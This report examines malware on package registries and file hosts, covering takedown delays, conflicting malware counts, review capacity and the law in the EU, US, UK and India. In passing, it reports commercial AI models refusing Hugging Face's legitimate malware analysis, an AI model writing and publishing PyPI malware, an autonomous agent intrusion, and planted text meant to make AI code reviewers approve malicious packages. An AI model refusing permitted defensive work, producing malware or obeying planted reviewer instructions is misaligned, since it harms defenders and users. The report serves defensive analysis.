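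Four files are weak evidence about Google Drive in general. Each record gives only one complaint time, so earlier complaints may be missing, and none shows when the attacker uploaded the file. Attackers can also take files offline themselves. A more worrying fifth record, for a Google Drive file that URLhaus (2025) listed in April 2025, still showed no takedown 13 months later, but it dates the complaint to May 2026.

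Old averages are also hard to compare because they depend on the starting point. abuse.ch (2018) counted from the complaint and found that hosts took just over three days on average, across 38,924 reports. A few months later, abuse.ch (2019) reported that malware sites stayed active for about eight and a half days on average.

Malimban says GitHub takes about two weeks to remove a repository that a user has flagged, while Cofense says Dropbox can take days. Neither explains the basis for the figure. Smaller hosts vary widely. Of the 56 Catbox addresses that URLhaus added between September 1 and November 19, 2025, only two were still online at the end of that period. URLhaus also lists six files on one small media host, three of which were still online, the oldest after almost three years.

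### Discord's expiring links

Anyone with the link could download a file uploaded to Discord, and Sophos found that these files used to stay up indefinitely unless somebody reported or deleted them. Discord relied heavily on its users to report abuse, but many targets weren't Discord users, so malware could stay up for months.

In late 2023 Discord announced that file links would become temporary. TechRadar's *Discord is switching to temporary links to stop malware* explains that a link shared outside the app stops working within 24 hours. Each link gets three new parts, including a unique signature, according to Bitdefender. These let Discord's servers check whether the link is genuine and still valid. Links inside the app refresh automatically, so people in a conversation shouldn't notice a change. Anyone who used Discord to store files for a website had to find another host.

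The effect of expiring links depends on how long an attack needs its link. If the package exmaple-tables contained a link to a Discord attachment, anyone who installed it two days later would get an error instead of the payload, unless the attacker had published a new version with a fresh link. A phishing campaign is barely affected if most victims click on the day the emails are sent. gHacks' *Discord makes file links temporary to fight abuse* made the same point about short campaigns, and added that attackers could upload files again or replace expired links.

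Some attackers continued to use Discord. ThreatDown's *New phishing campaign uses Discord for payload delivery* describes a campaign, related to one from June 2024, that kept malicious programs at two Discord addresses. Check Point Research found attackers using Discord again in 2025. These cases don't show whether such abuse became less common.

The evidence that attackers moved elsewhere is also weak. Mertens found a great deal of malware on Catbox in 2025, and abuse of GitHub rose, as one would expect if Discord had become less convenient. But attackers may have been using more hosts. Researchers could test this with URLhaus, which records the date and host of each address, by comparing monthly totals for Discord, Catbox and GitHub before and after the change.

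Discord could make its file links expire with little disruption to users because its main purpose is conversation. A cloud drive that did the same would annoy far more people, since many of its users share links they expect to work for years.

### When the payload is on someone else's domain

In March 2024 an attacker uploaded a package called yocolor to PyPI. It did little except install a tampered copy of colorama, a popular Python library, from a domain that resembled PyPI's own download address. Checkmarx's *Attack on Software Supply Chains Using Fake Python Infrastructure* found that the attacker was also spreading the malware through GitHub repositories.

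PyPI's *Malware Distribution and Domain Abuse* (2024) gives the timeline. PyPI received the first report of yocolor five hours after the upload and removed the package about 40 hours after the upload. Four minutes later, it emailed the company through which the attacker had registered the domain. That registrar took almost six days to reply, and said only that it had notified the domain's holder, presumably the attacker. The domain stopped working on March 18, 12 days after PyPI removed the package. Until then, PyPI couldn't stop the malicious GitHub repositories or installed copies of yocolor from using it.

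The same person had registered a second look-alike domain. This time PyPI also contacted Cloudflare, which provided the domain's nameservers, the computers browsers use to find a site. According to its form, Cloudflare couldn't remove content from a website and would forward the report to the hosting company and the site's owner. The reporter couldn't opt out of either. A malicious owner could therefore learn what investigators knew and move the payload before anyone acted. The second domain stopped working ten days after PyPI's email.

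PyPI counted only 116 downloads of yocolor, including those by mirrors and researchers, so few people probably ran it. The same delays would do far more harm if attackers hijacked a library like LiteLLM.

Attackers can also use chat services to control malware after it reaches a machine. VPNCentral's *ZiChatBot malware abuses Zulip APIs after hiding in PyPI packages* describes three packages whose malware received commands through Zulip, a legitimate team chat service. PyPI could delete the packages, but only Zulip could close the accounts and channels used to control machines already infected.

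### Sharing indicators

Security companies warn one another by sharing indicators, data that help others recognise an attack, such as a file's fingerprint or a payload's address. URLhaus passes submissions to antivirus companies, other security providers and blocklist operators, according to its *About* page. A platform can use the same data to find malicious files on its own servers.

Blocklists work badly against malware hosted on popular services. URLhaus's blocklist included the Google Drive file from June 22, but the nine outside lists on URLhaus's record, including one from its partner Spamhaus, did not. Those lists block whole domains, so listing the file would have meant blocking all of Google Drive.

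Attackers also change links often. Cofense's *The New Era of Phishing* (2026) reports that 76% of the links that began an infection in 2025 were unique to one customer. But 94% reused the same infrastructure, so information about it should stay useful for longer than a list of links. On a cloud drive, the most useful clue may be the account behind the files, and usually only the service can see which other files that account holds.

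Public warnings about malware can spread slowly and may not reach the service hosting the file. Mertens found the Catbox address of a Windows driver in 13 malware samples and published it on a public security website in July 2025. URLhaus didn't add the address until November 14, and the file was still online five days later.

A registry can shorten some of these delays by sending the payload's address to the service hosting it and to URLhaus as soon as a reviewer confirms the malware, without waiting to remove the package. The registry should also say that the address came from a live attack and attach the lines of code that fetch the payload, because an abuse team that sees only an encrypted file may have no way to tell that it is malicious.

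## Whether AI-generated volume overwhelms the defences

Attackers with AI tools can write, describe and publish malicious packages faster than before. This overwhelms a platform only if they do it on a large scale and each extra package takes up reviewers' time. Published malware counts are poor evidence of whether either condition holds. Companies' counts differ by a factor of almost 40, and no company gives a figure for how much of the malware AI wrote.

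### What the rival counts include

Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, more than 99% of them on npm. ReversingLabs' *RL SSCS Report 2026* (2026) reports 10,819 on npm, nearly 90% of the company's detections, which implies a total of about 12,000 across all registries. Both companies sell products that detect such packages.

Most of the gap comes from what Sonatype counts as malicious. It labels 55.9% of the packages "repository abuse", meaning somebody used the registry to earn something, such as cryptocurrency rewards or clicks on spam links. Another 27.5% are "potentially unwanted", a category that includes empty packages, demonstrations with passwords left in the code and tools for running spam bots. Sonatype says these don't necessarily harm the person who installs them. Packages that steal passwords and keys make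 up 3.9%, loaders 2.7% and back doors 2.1%.

Without the two nuisance categories, Sonatype's total would be about 75,000, still six times that of ReversingLabs. The real number of harmful packages is probably below 75,000. Sonatype's shares add up to 100% even though one package can both fetch a payload and steal passwords, so they are probably shares of labels rather than packages, and harmful packages tend to have several labels. The rest of the gap may come from near-copies that only one company counts separately, or from malware that ReversingLabs missed.

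The software company JFrog gives a third figure of 171,592 "unique malicious package instances" in 2025, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev. A single flood of about 150,000 npm packages that autumn explains much of the difference between the three figures.

| Company | Malicious packages counted for 2025 | Remainder without the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | 454,648 | About 305,000 |
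| JFrog, per daily.dev | 171,592 | About 22,000, if JFrog counted the flood |
| ReversingLabs | About 12,000 | About 12,000, since the flood alone exceeds the total |

The growth rates differ just as much. ReversingLabs found 73% more malicious packages across all registries than in 2024, while JFrog's figure for npm rose by 451%. By every count, npm had a much worse year.

Sonatype's count then fell to 21,764 malicious packages in the first quarter of 2026, or about 1,700 a week (Sonatype, 2026). At that rate the year's total would be less than a fifth of 2025's, although attackers' AI tools certainly didn't get worse over the winter. OpenSourceMalware, which collects reports of individual threats, adds a median of 1,000 a week to its database. So outside a flood, the two independent counts are within a factor of two of each other.

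Even one company's running totals can be hard to compare. Sonatype logged 1,233,219 malicious packages from 2019 to the end of 2025 and another 21,764 in the next three months. It then gave the total since 2017 as 1,346,867, about 92,000 more than the sum of those two figures. Malware from 2017 and 2018 could hardly account for the difference, so Sonatype has probably revised its older figures.

### The IndonesianFoods flood

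Sonatype says the flood, which it calls IndonesianFoods, added more than 150,000 packages to npm in a couple of days. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* doesn't use that name but almost certainly describes the same flood, since the registry, year and size match.

The packages had no real function and stole nothing, and many were copies of one another. Each contained a small settings file linking it to the cryptocurrency wallet of someone collecting tokens from tea, a blockchain scheme meant to reward open-source developers for useful work. The operators made the packages look useful by having them list one another as dependencies, in circles, and used software to publish new ones automatically from several accounts. Sonatype had found about 15,000 packages of this kind in April 2024, so the idea was at least a year and a half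 old.

A flood like this still uses up storage and bandwidth, clutters search results and makes anyone who installs one of the packages download a chain of useless others too, so a registry has good reason to delete it all. But a company that reads "454,648 malicious packages" as the number of threats to its own computers will badly overestimate the danger.

The flood of 150,000 packages did not require AI. An ordinary script could have generated them, because their names followed predictable patterns and their code was minimal or copied. A language model may have written the script, but the financial incentive explains the number of packages better than AI authorship does.

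### Fewer malicious packages on PyPI

Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that ReversingLabs detected 1,575 malicious packages on PyPI in 2024 and 891 in 2025, a fall of 43%. Detections on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software, fell 60%. Attackers on PyPI could use the same AI tools as attackers on npm, so AI alone can't explain the rise in malicious packages on npm.

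ReversingLabs links the fall to compulsory two-factor authentication, trusted publishing and similar measures, which it thinks pushed attackers towards registries with weaker controls. This is only partly convincing, because those measures make it harder to hijack somebody else's project, but most of PyPI's malware arrives in new projects, whose owners can pass two-factor authentication. npm may simply have attracted attackers because it is much bigger.

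ReversingLabs also probably saw only part of the malware on PyPI, which handled more than 2,000 reports in 2025. Some of those were duplicates or mistakes, but probably no more than half. The improvement also didn't last. OpenSourceMalware found that from January to mid-May 2026, malware grew faster on PyPI than on npm relative to its starting level, largely because the same campaigns were publishing on both. One campaign stole passwords and sent them out through Telegram bots, and its uploads to both registries jumped in the same week of April.

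### How anyone knows that AI wrote it

The strongest evidence of AI involvement comes from records of the work itself. Anthropic could say that its model wrote and published malware on PyPI because the company had the logs. The co-author line naming Claude in the PromptMink case is nearly as good, though it shows only that an agent installed malware, not that it wrote any. For almost everything else, researchers have to guess from the finished product whether AI was involved.

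*AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution*, a 2025 report by the security company Trend Micro, describes fake GitHub repositories that offered game cheats, cracked software and cryptocurrency tools. They contained only a README file, and every link in it led to a malicious archive. Trend Micro judged that AI had helped write the text, citing its excessive emoji, odd phrasing, clickable logo and very orderly layout.

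All of those signs are in the text. The malware was a disguised Lua program that delivered a password stealer, and researchers had described a close relative in October 2024, when the attackers were still luring victims with fake web pages. An existing operation seems to have used AI to advertise its malware better. Island later found SmartLoader, the loader in these archives, in the FakeGit repositories too.

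Emoji and tidy headings in a README are weak evidence of malice, because honest developers also use AI to write READMEs. Suppose 1% of new projects are malicious, and 80% of malicious projects and half of honest ones have a README that looks AI-written. Of 10,000 new projects, 80 malicious ones and 4,950 honest ones would have such a README. A reviewer who opened all of these would find malware in 1.6% of them, compared with 1% if she picked projects at random. The signs will also fade as models write more naturally, and attackers can already ask for plainer prose.

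In July 2026, analysts at Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that AI now lets an attacker wrap a back door in thousands of lines of coherent, well-commented code, then rename, restructure and re-encrypt every copy so that no two match. AWS doesn't say how many such packages it has seen or what share of all malware they make up. It is partly describing what attackers can do, which is a weaker claim than saying that most of them do it.

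The registries are also worried. In May 2026, a group that included the organisations behind PyPI, RubyGems and Maven Central (the main Java registry) wrote in OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* that attackers use AI to produce novel attacks that are harder to detect, and to produce them faster. The statement included no data and was meant to persuade companies to pay for registries, but that doesn't make it wrong, since these organisations see the uploads.

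A platform also needs to know how many reports its staff can handle, because someone may have to review a package whether or not AI wrote it.

### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose that a platform has one reviewer on duty for eight hours a day, and that judging a report takes her 30 minutes on average. She can handle 16 reports a day. If reports arrive at random times and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time between a report's arrival and her decision:

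average time in hours = 8 ÷ (16 − reports a day)

These are working hours, so a report that arrives in the evening also waits until morning.

| Reports a day | Share of the reviewer's time | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (PyPI's average in 2025) | 34% | 0.8 hours |
| 8 (PyPI's average in the year to May 2026) | 50% | 1 hour |
| 14 | 88% | 4 hours |
| 15.5 | 97% | 16 hours |

As daily reports increase, the wait barely changes at first and then rises steeply. Going from 5.5 reports a day to 8 adds about a quarter of an hour, while going from 14 to 15.5 adds 12 hours. A reviewer who is busy 97% of the time has almost no slack, so one bad morning creates a backlog that takes days to clear. At 16 or more reports a day, the formula no longer applies because the queue never settles. At 20 a day, the queue grows by four every day, and after a month a new report joins a queue of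 120, which is more than a week's work.

The exact figures depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, the average time to clear a report would be about 2.3 hours at 14 reports a day and 8.3 hours at 15.5, so it would still rise sharply near the limit.

By this estimate, PyPI is not close to being overwhelmed. The thirty-minute assumption is also pessimistic, since in 2024 its staff spent less than a minute on most of the cases they closed within a day. Yet about a third of reports in 2025 took longer than four hours. The queue can't explain those delays, which probably come from nights, weekends and difficult cases.

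The formula also leaves out the time before anyone reports a malicious package. In July 2025 attackers phished four PyPI maintainers, then published two malicious releases of the package num2words. The releases were up for hours before anyone reported them (Hopper 2026, *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*), and a reviewer with no backlog would not have shortened that time.

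### One decision for 150,000 packages

Reviewing the IndonesianFoods packages one at a time in that queue would have taken 75,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work. AWS went from its first detection rule to the last package in less than three weeks and did most of the work in the final six days. It turned on the rule, paired with an AI system, on October 24, 2025. By November 7 its researchers had seen thousands of flagged packages and suspected a single campaign. They checked the results, contacted the Open Source Security Foundation the next day, and then submitted packages in bulk until November 12. Each package got a malware advisory within about half an hour.

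They could do this because they judged the campaign as a whole, using rules that combined the wallet file, the lack of original code, the predictable names and the circular dependencies. The wallet file alone would not have been enough, since honest developers could also join the tea scheme.

When similar packages are grouped, a reviewer's work depends on the number of malware families and hardly on the number of packages. Grouping is easy when attackers reuse code. In 2025, Sonatype linked more than 800 packages to Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group, and traced 341 of them to 32 originals. At 30 minutes each, reviewing all 341 would take about 170 hours, compared with 16 hours for the 32 originals.

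A single decision about thousands of packages can wrongly remove many harmless ones, so a reviewer should check a random sample first. If she opens 300 packages from the group and finds no harmless one, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the group is harmless. At a minute each, this takes five hours. In a group of 150,000, though, 1% would still be 1,500 harmless packages, which is a good reason to quarantine the group before deleting it.

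AI could do real harm by rewriting every copy of a malware family so thoroughly that nobody recognises the family. Each package would then need its own investigation, and Lazarus's 341 packages would again take 170 hours. A reviewer who already gets 5.5 reports a day has room for about ten more, so an attacker who published just 11 such packages a day would push her past her limit.

To evade detection, an attacker would have to vary more than the code. The packages also need accounts to publish them and a server to deliver the payload, and aged accounts and fresh servers cost more time and money than a rewritten file. In the npm flood of August 2026, the packages varied slightly, but researchers still linked nearly 800 of them by how they fetched their payload. A platform that groups uploads by account, server or method of fetching the payload is much less vulnerable to rewritten code than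 one that relies on fingerprints.

AWS has seen attackers defeat grouping in another way, by splitting one attack across several packages. One package stores an encrypted file disguised as settings, another contains the code to decrypt it, and a third, often published later, fetches and runs the payload. Each looks harmless on its own, so a reviewer may clear all three before there is any family to group, unless her tools follow the dependencies between them.

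### Who does the reviewing

PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, who has some help but also builds the tools. A full-time employee works about 40 hours a week, and the eight hours a day in the queue example, weekends included, would take 56. Triage alone would take 28 hours a week at eight reports a day and 30 minutes a report.

Other registries are no better off. In *The terrible economics of package registries and how to fix them*, a talk at a developer conference in 2026, Michael Winser described registries whose costs are rising while their grants and donations shrink. Winser co-founded Alpha-Omega, a fund backed by Amazon, Citi, Google and Microsoft that pays for security work on open-source software. He said that 25 to 30 people in total run all of these registries. One registry he described has seven people, two paid through Alpha-Omega and the rest volunteers.

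*Open Source Package Ecosystem* (Winser, 2025), a data page published alongside the talk, lists ten people for npm, five each for PyPI and Maven Central, and three each for RubyGems and Rust's crates.io. These figures are rough, since Winser has said he used Claude to make the charts, and the page is dated January 2025 but mentions a worm from that September. The npm figure seems particularly low if it is meant to include GitHub's security staff.

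Money for security is short even where other costs are covered. Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters* lists malware among a registry's four largest costs, with bandwidth, storage and computing. PyPI pays nothing for bandwidth because Fastly donates it, a contribution Winser values at more than $1.8 million a month. Charging for downloads would therefore not free up money for security, and Winser expects heavy users would respond by keeping their own copies.

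On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Winser suggested a budget of about $5 million a year for each of ten large registries, rising to $10 million. This was arithmetic for the sake of argument, and he didn't split it into categories. His data page does put prices on some work that nobody has funded:

- $500,000 to $2 million a year for malware detection around the clock, with machine learning
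- $300,000 to $500,000 a year for a team that can respond to incidents at any hour
- $150,000 to $250,000 a year for each additional security specialist

The detection system alone would take between 10% and 40% of a $5 million budget. Alpha-Omega's annual budget is a little over $7 million, which has to cover much more than registries and depends on backers renewing their support each year. According to Open Source Security, the fund keeps a year's salary in reserve for each security post it pays for, so that it can give notice before the money stops.

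The growing number of legitimate uploads also takes up capacity. PyPI went from about 360 new projects a day in 2025 to nearly 900 by the spring of 2026, and OpenSSF attributes much of the acceleration in open-source publishing to AI. With that increase, a scanner with a fixed false-positive rate raises about two and a half times as many false alarms. AI may strain reviewers more through the harmless software it helps people publish than through malware.

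### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same tools at low cost. PyPI received 1.54 million releases in 2025 and npm 11.18 million, by Sonatype's count. At 2.3 cents a package, which is what the research scanner PyGuard costs, scanning every release would have cost PyPI about $35,000 and npm about $257,000. Hiring one more security specialist would cost PyPI several times its scanning bill.

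At $200,000 a year, a specialist costs roughly $100 an hour, so a 30-minute review costs about $50, more than 2,000 times as much as the model's review. It therefore makes sense for the model to read every package and for a person to review only the cases it can't settle. PyGuard's trial on PyPI produced about two alerts a day, which would add less than 15 minutes to the average wait in the queue example.

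These sums leave out the cost of the engineers who keep such a system running, which accounts for much of Winser's higher estimate. They also hold only if the model's judgement is good, and a package that fools the model could reach users without a person ever seeing it. AWS expects attackers to plant text in comments, README files and test data instructing an AI reviewer to approve the code or skip a file. The weapons-related text in the PyPI malware of June 2026 was already an attempt to confuse one.

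### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face reported that an attacker had broken into part of its systems. Over one weekend, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, software agents uploaded a malicious data set, exploited flaws in the system that processes such files, gained wider access and stole cloud credentials and other internal keys. Hugging Face said the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and involved tens of thousands of automated actions. It hadn't said who was responsible or which model the agents used. It found no sign that the attacker had altered the public models or data sets.

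This would appear as one malicious data set in a malware count. The agents made up for the small number of uploads by working quickly when most offices are empty, and they attacked the systems a hub needs to handle files. A platform should assume that any upload may attack the computer that opens it, and give that computer no useful credentials.

AI helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion and work out what had happened. But when its staff gave the attack data to leading commercial models, the models' safety rules blocked the work, because analysing malware looks a lot like making it. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

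Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. Most registries would need someone to choose, set up and maintain it. Axios also reported at the time that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. A simpler precaution is to run a few old malware samples through the commercial model the platform already uses. If it refuses to analyse them, staff can arrange special access with the provider or find a substitute before they need it.

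## What the law requires of hosts

A host that ignores a well-founded malware report can become liable for the harm in the European Union, but usually not in the United States. British law is closer to the European approach. None of the three sets a deadline in hours for removing malware, but India does.

### Who counts as a host in the EU

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, applies to services anywhere in the world that have a substantial connection to the EU, such as a large number of users there. Being accessible from the EU isn't enough. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's law database, lists the DSA as in force.

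Under the DSA, a hosting service stores information at its users' request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes that information available to the public, and it has more duties. GitHub, npm and PyPI are online platforms. Google Drive is mainly a host, because most files are private or reach only people who have the link, and the DSA does not treat cloud storage as a platform if publishing is a minor feature. Catbox is harder to classify because anyone can open its links. Discord is probably both, since the platform rules exclude private messages but can cover open channels.

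PyPI probably isn't exempt from the DSA just because it is free and depends largely on donations, although the law covers services "normally provided for remuneration". The European Commission applies the DSA's strictest rules to Wikipedia, which is also free and belongs to a non-profit that depends on donations.

### When the liability shield ends

The DSA protects a host from liability for what its users upload until the host knows that a particular item is illegal. The host then has to act "expeditiously" to remove the item or block access to it. The DSA sets no fixed deadline, but the six weeks GitHub took to handle one developer's report of two copied repositories would be hard to defend.

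Malware isn't always illegal, so a host has to work out whether the malware it stores is. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise the distribution of programs designed mainly for such attacks, but only if the distributor intends somebody to use them that way. The password stealer that exmaple-tables installs is therefore illegal content, while the same code in a researcher's labelled collection of samples usually isn't.

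A host doesn't lose its protection just because it knows in general that its service contains illegal material. GitHub may have known that somebody was running the FakeGit campaign, but that doesn't count as knowing of any particular repository. The published list of 10,000 repositories was specific enough to count, and GitHub acted on it. Whether GitHub also knew of the repositories the developer later added to the article depends on whether anyone there read the addition. A host also doesn't gain this knowledge simply by running a search function or recommending items, so Hugging Face didn't legally know of the fake OpenAI repository merely because it was on the trending list.

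The DSA forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor uploads, and it lets hosts scan voluntarily without losing their liability protection. But a host that learns of illegal content from a scan has to act. Hugging Face labels files "infected" but leaves them available, so it may be taking a legal risk whenever that label is correct. A "suspicious" label is much weaker evidence, particularly from a scanner that flags any model able to run code.

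A host that loses the liability exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) isn't automatically liable. A victim still needs grounds to sue under national law, which the DSA doesn't supply. Regulators can act more directly, by fining a host up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA's own rules on handling reports and removals.

### Notices, reasons and appeals

Every host, however small, must let anyone report illegal content electronically. A proper notice gives the exact location, explains why the content is illegal, and usually includes the reporter's name and email address. Such a notice ends the host's protection from liability if a careful host could see the problem without a detailed legal examination. A notice that points to the lines of code that steal passwords would meet this test, but one that says only "this repository looks suspicious" would not. PyPI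 shows its report button only to logged-in users, so it probably relies on its email address for reports to meet the requirement that anyone can report.

Hosts must also explain removals to the uploader. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that all hosting services owe these explanations, called statements of reasons. A statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground, the ways to challenge the decision and whether software was involved. Blocking access counts as a restriction, so PyPI owes a statement when it quarantines a project, even automatically. npm says the publisher of a blocked package "may" receive a notification, which looks too weak for publishers in the EU.

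Attackers are also entitled to a statement of reasons, and could learn from it what to change. But the DSA only requires hosts to give facts and doesn't require them to disclose their scanners' rules, so a host can name the malicious file without revealing how it found it. A host doesn't have to write to uploaders whose contact details it lacks, or explain the removal of deceptive high-volume commercial content. The exception for commercial content fits the 150,000 token-farming packages on npm well, but it fits the August flood of password stealers less well, since malware isn't obviously commercial.

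Online platforms have further duties. They must:

- hear appeals free of charge for six months, with a person involved in the decision
- cooperate with independent dispute bodies
- suspend users who frequently upload manifestly illegal content, after a warning
- stop processing notices for a time from people who frequently send unfounded ones
- give priority to trusted flaggers, organisations to which a national regulator has granted that status for their expertise and independence

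Trusted flaggers are different from PyPI's trusted reporters, whom PyPI chooses itself. A security company could be either, both or neither.

Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from most of these further duties and from publishing yearly reports. GitHub does not qualify because it is part of Microsoft. The Python Software Foundation, which had 14 staff and a budget of about $5 million in late 2025, almost certainly qualifies, but it still has to accept notices and explain its quarantines. PyPI's dashboard for judging reporters and its contact with owners of quarantined projects go beyond what the law requires.

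The DSA requires a large file-sharing service to accept notices, explain removals and report once a year. But if the service isn't also a platform, the DSA doesn't give users whose files it wrongly deletes the right to an internal appeal that they would have on GitHub.

### What GitHub and others report

All but the smallest platforms file their statements of reasons in a public database. The European Commission counted 3.7 billion statements from 365 platforms in six months, 42% of them for fully automated decisions. The Commission's *API and Schema*, which sets out the permitted categories, includes phishing but has no entry for malware. A platform that deletes a password stealer might file it under fraud or under "other violation" of its terms, so counting malware removals in the database requires reading the free-text explanations.

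According to the European Commission, platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms. Under such terms, GitHub can enforce a rule against malware without proving that the uploader committed a crime. The Commission also says that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, but that figure covers every kind of content, so we can infer little about malware from it.

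Platforms have used a standard format for their yearly reports since July 2025, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. GitHub's *Developer policy update* says its transparency site covers abuse-related restrictions, appeals and reinstatements for all of 2025. The best-known figure from that release, reported in TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, is the 645 claims GitHub received under copyright law that a project helped people bypass technical protection, up 41% in a year.

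Platforms also publish how many EU users they have each month, because platforms with more than 45 million face the strictest rules. GitHub was well below that limit in early 2023, when it reported 10 to 11 million. Gorman's *Update file dmca.md* gives an even lower figure for GitLab.com, about 2.14 million in December 2025, up from 1.73 million in June.

Few people seem to use the formal DSA channel on some services. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, received only about 70 notices in the second half of 2024, including 16 about fraud and 13 about copyright. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) warns that people increasingly use AI to abuse the DSA and the American copyright procedure.

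### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security rules for products that contain software, from baby monitors to operating systems. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027. It mainly regulates manufacturers, and hosting software on an open repository or through a package manager does not by itself count as putting it on the market. A host becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity, which might include a paid app marketplace but not npm's free public registry.

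Under the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a person who shares open-source code on a public repository isn't placing it on the market either. The Commission published the final guidance in July 2026. It isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to follow it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

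The CRA sets lighter duties for open-source stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to specific open-source products meant for commercial use and keep them viable. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some attacks, but nobody can fine it for breaking the rules. The Python Software Foundation looks like a steward of the Python language. Hosting software can count as support, but the Foundation doesn't keep each of PyPI's hundreds of thousands of packages viable, so it isn't a steward of them all.

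Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes the new reporting site, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix, and for an incident, it is due within a month of the fuller notification. Manufacturers must also tell affected users.

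A severe incident includes one that could put malicious code into a product or onto its users' systems. The hijacking of LiteLLM would qualify. The company behind it sells a commercial edition, so it would probably have to send the early warning if the attack happened today. PyPI wouldn't, because it only hosted the library. The only "manufacturer" of the impostor package exmaple-tables is the attacker, so nobody has to report anything. The duty covers account takeovers of commercial products but not most of the malicious packages that registries remove.

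It isn't clear when stewards have to start reporting, but it is probably December 2027. The CRA places their duty in Article 24, which applies only from then, while the article on manufacturers' reports took effect earlier. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the two duties together, as if both began in September, but the text of the law should prevail. A steward that reports before December 2027 is therefore probably volunteering, and the CRA protects volunteers from extra obligations.

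A registry therefore has no reporting duty as a host, though its operator may have one for its own software. If attackers exploited a flaw in a desktop program that GitHub or Dropbox sells, the company would have to report it. Larger cloud companies must also secure their own systems under a separate directive, NIS2. The Commission proposed amending NIS2 in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission's new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act* (2026).

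### The United States

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a host as the publisher of what somebody else posted. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a host keeps this protection even after being told about a harmful post, which is the opposite of the European rule.

The protection covers malicious software too. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), people who had lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app sued Apple for distributing it. The appeals court found that Section 230 blocked the claims about hosting the app, including one under the federal computer-crime law. It did not block claims about Apple's own statements that its store was safe, though these failed for another reason. Section 230 may therefore not protect a registry from claims that it falsely advertised its packages as malware-free.

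Section 230 separately protects hosts that, in good faith, remove material they consider objectionable. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a court applied the law's protection for filtering tools to an antivirus company that had blocked another firm's programs. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a court refused that protection to a security company accused of blocking a rival's software to harm competition. npm could also be denied protection if it blocked a harmless tool for competing with a Microsoft product. If npm removed a package by honest mistake, the maintainer would have little legal recourse, since no general federal law requires a host to explain a removal or hear an appeal.

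Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal prosecution. But spreading harmful code is an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act only if a person knowingly transmits it and intends the damage. A host whose servers automatically deliver a stranger's file doesn't have that intent, even if its abuse team is slow. Prosecutors can charge hosts that help attackers on purpose. In 2021, four men pleaded guilty to running a hosting business for malware operators. The business moved its customers to new addresses when security companies blocked the old ones.

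The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to hold passive services responsible. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it ruled that failing to remove terrorist content was not enough to make a platform an accomplice in an attack. In March 2026 it decided *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case. GitHub interprets the ruling to mean that services aren't automatically liable for users' infringement without evidence that they intended to encourage it or materially contributed. GitHub benefits from this reading, and Section 230 doesn't cover copyright. But the two rulings make it less likely that a court would hold a host liable for malware merely because it was slow to act.

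### The United Kingdom and India

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services on which users can encounter content that other users upload. Content includes "data of any description", so the Act can cover software. Services must assess the risk of illegal content and take such content down swiftly once they know about it. The largest fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act has no general exemption for small firms or non-profits, so PyPI probably has more duties in Britain than in the EU, although what a service must do depends on its size and risk.

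This law's list of priority crimes doesn't include computer-misuse offences, and crimes not on the list count only if the victims are individuals. Malware that steals a shopper's bank login would count, and could also fall under the priority offence of supplying articles for use in fraud. Malware aimed only at a company's servers might not count. The host must act if it has reasonable grounds to infer that the upload is criminal, including that the uploader had the required intent.

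British law also requires less intent than the American offence. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used in an attack. In theory, that could apply to a host that had confirmed a file was malware and left it up.

India is the clearest exception to the lack of deadlines. Its rules for online intermediaries bar users from uploading software viruses, among other material. In February 2026, the government cut the time a host has to resolve a complaint about such material from 72 hours to 36. A host that misses this deadline risks losing its protection from liability. The same amendment gives hosts three hours to comply with a removal order from a court or the government. A separate 2022 order requires service providers to report certain cyber incidents, including the spread of malicious code, within six hours. These rules would be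 hard to enforce against a small American non-profit with no office in India.

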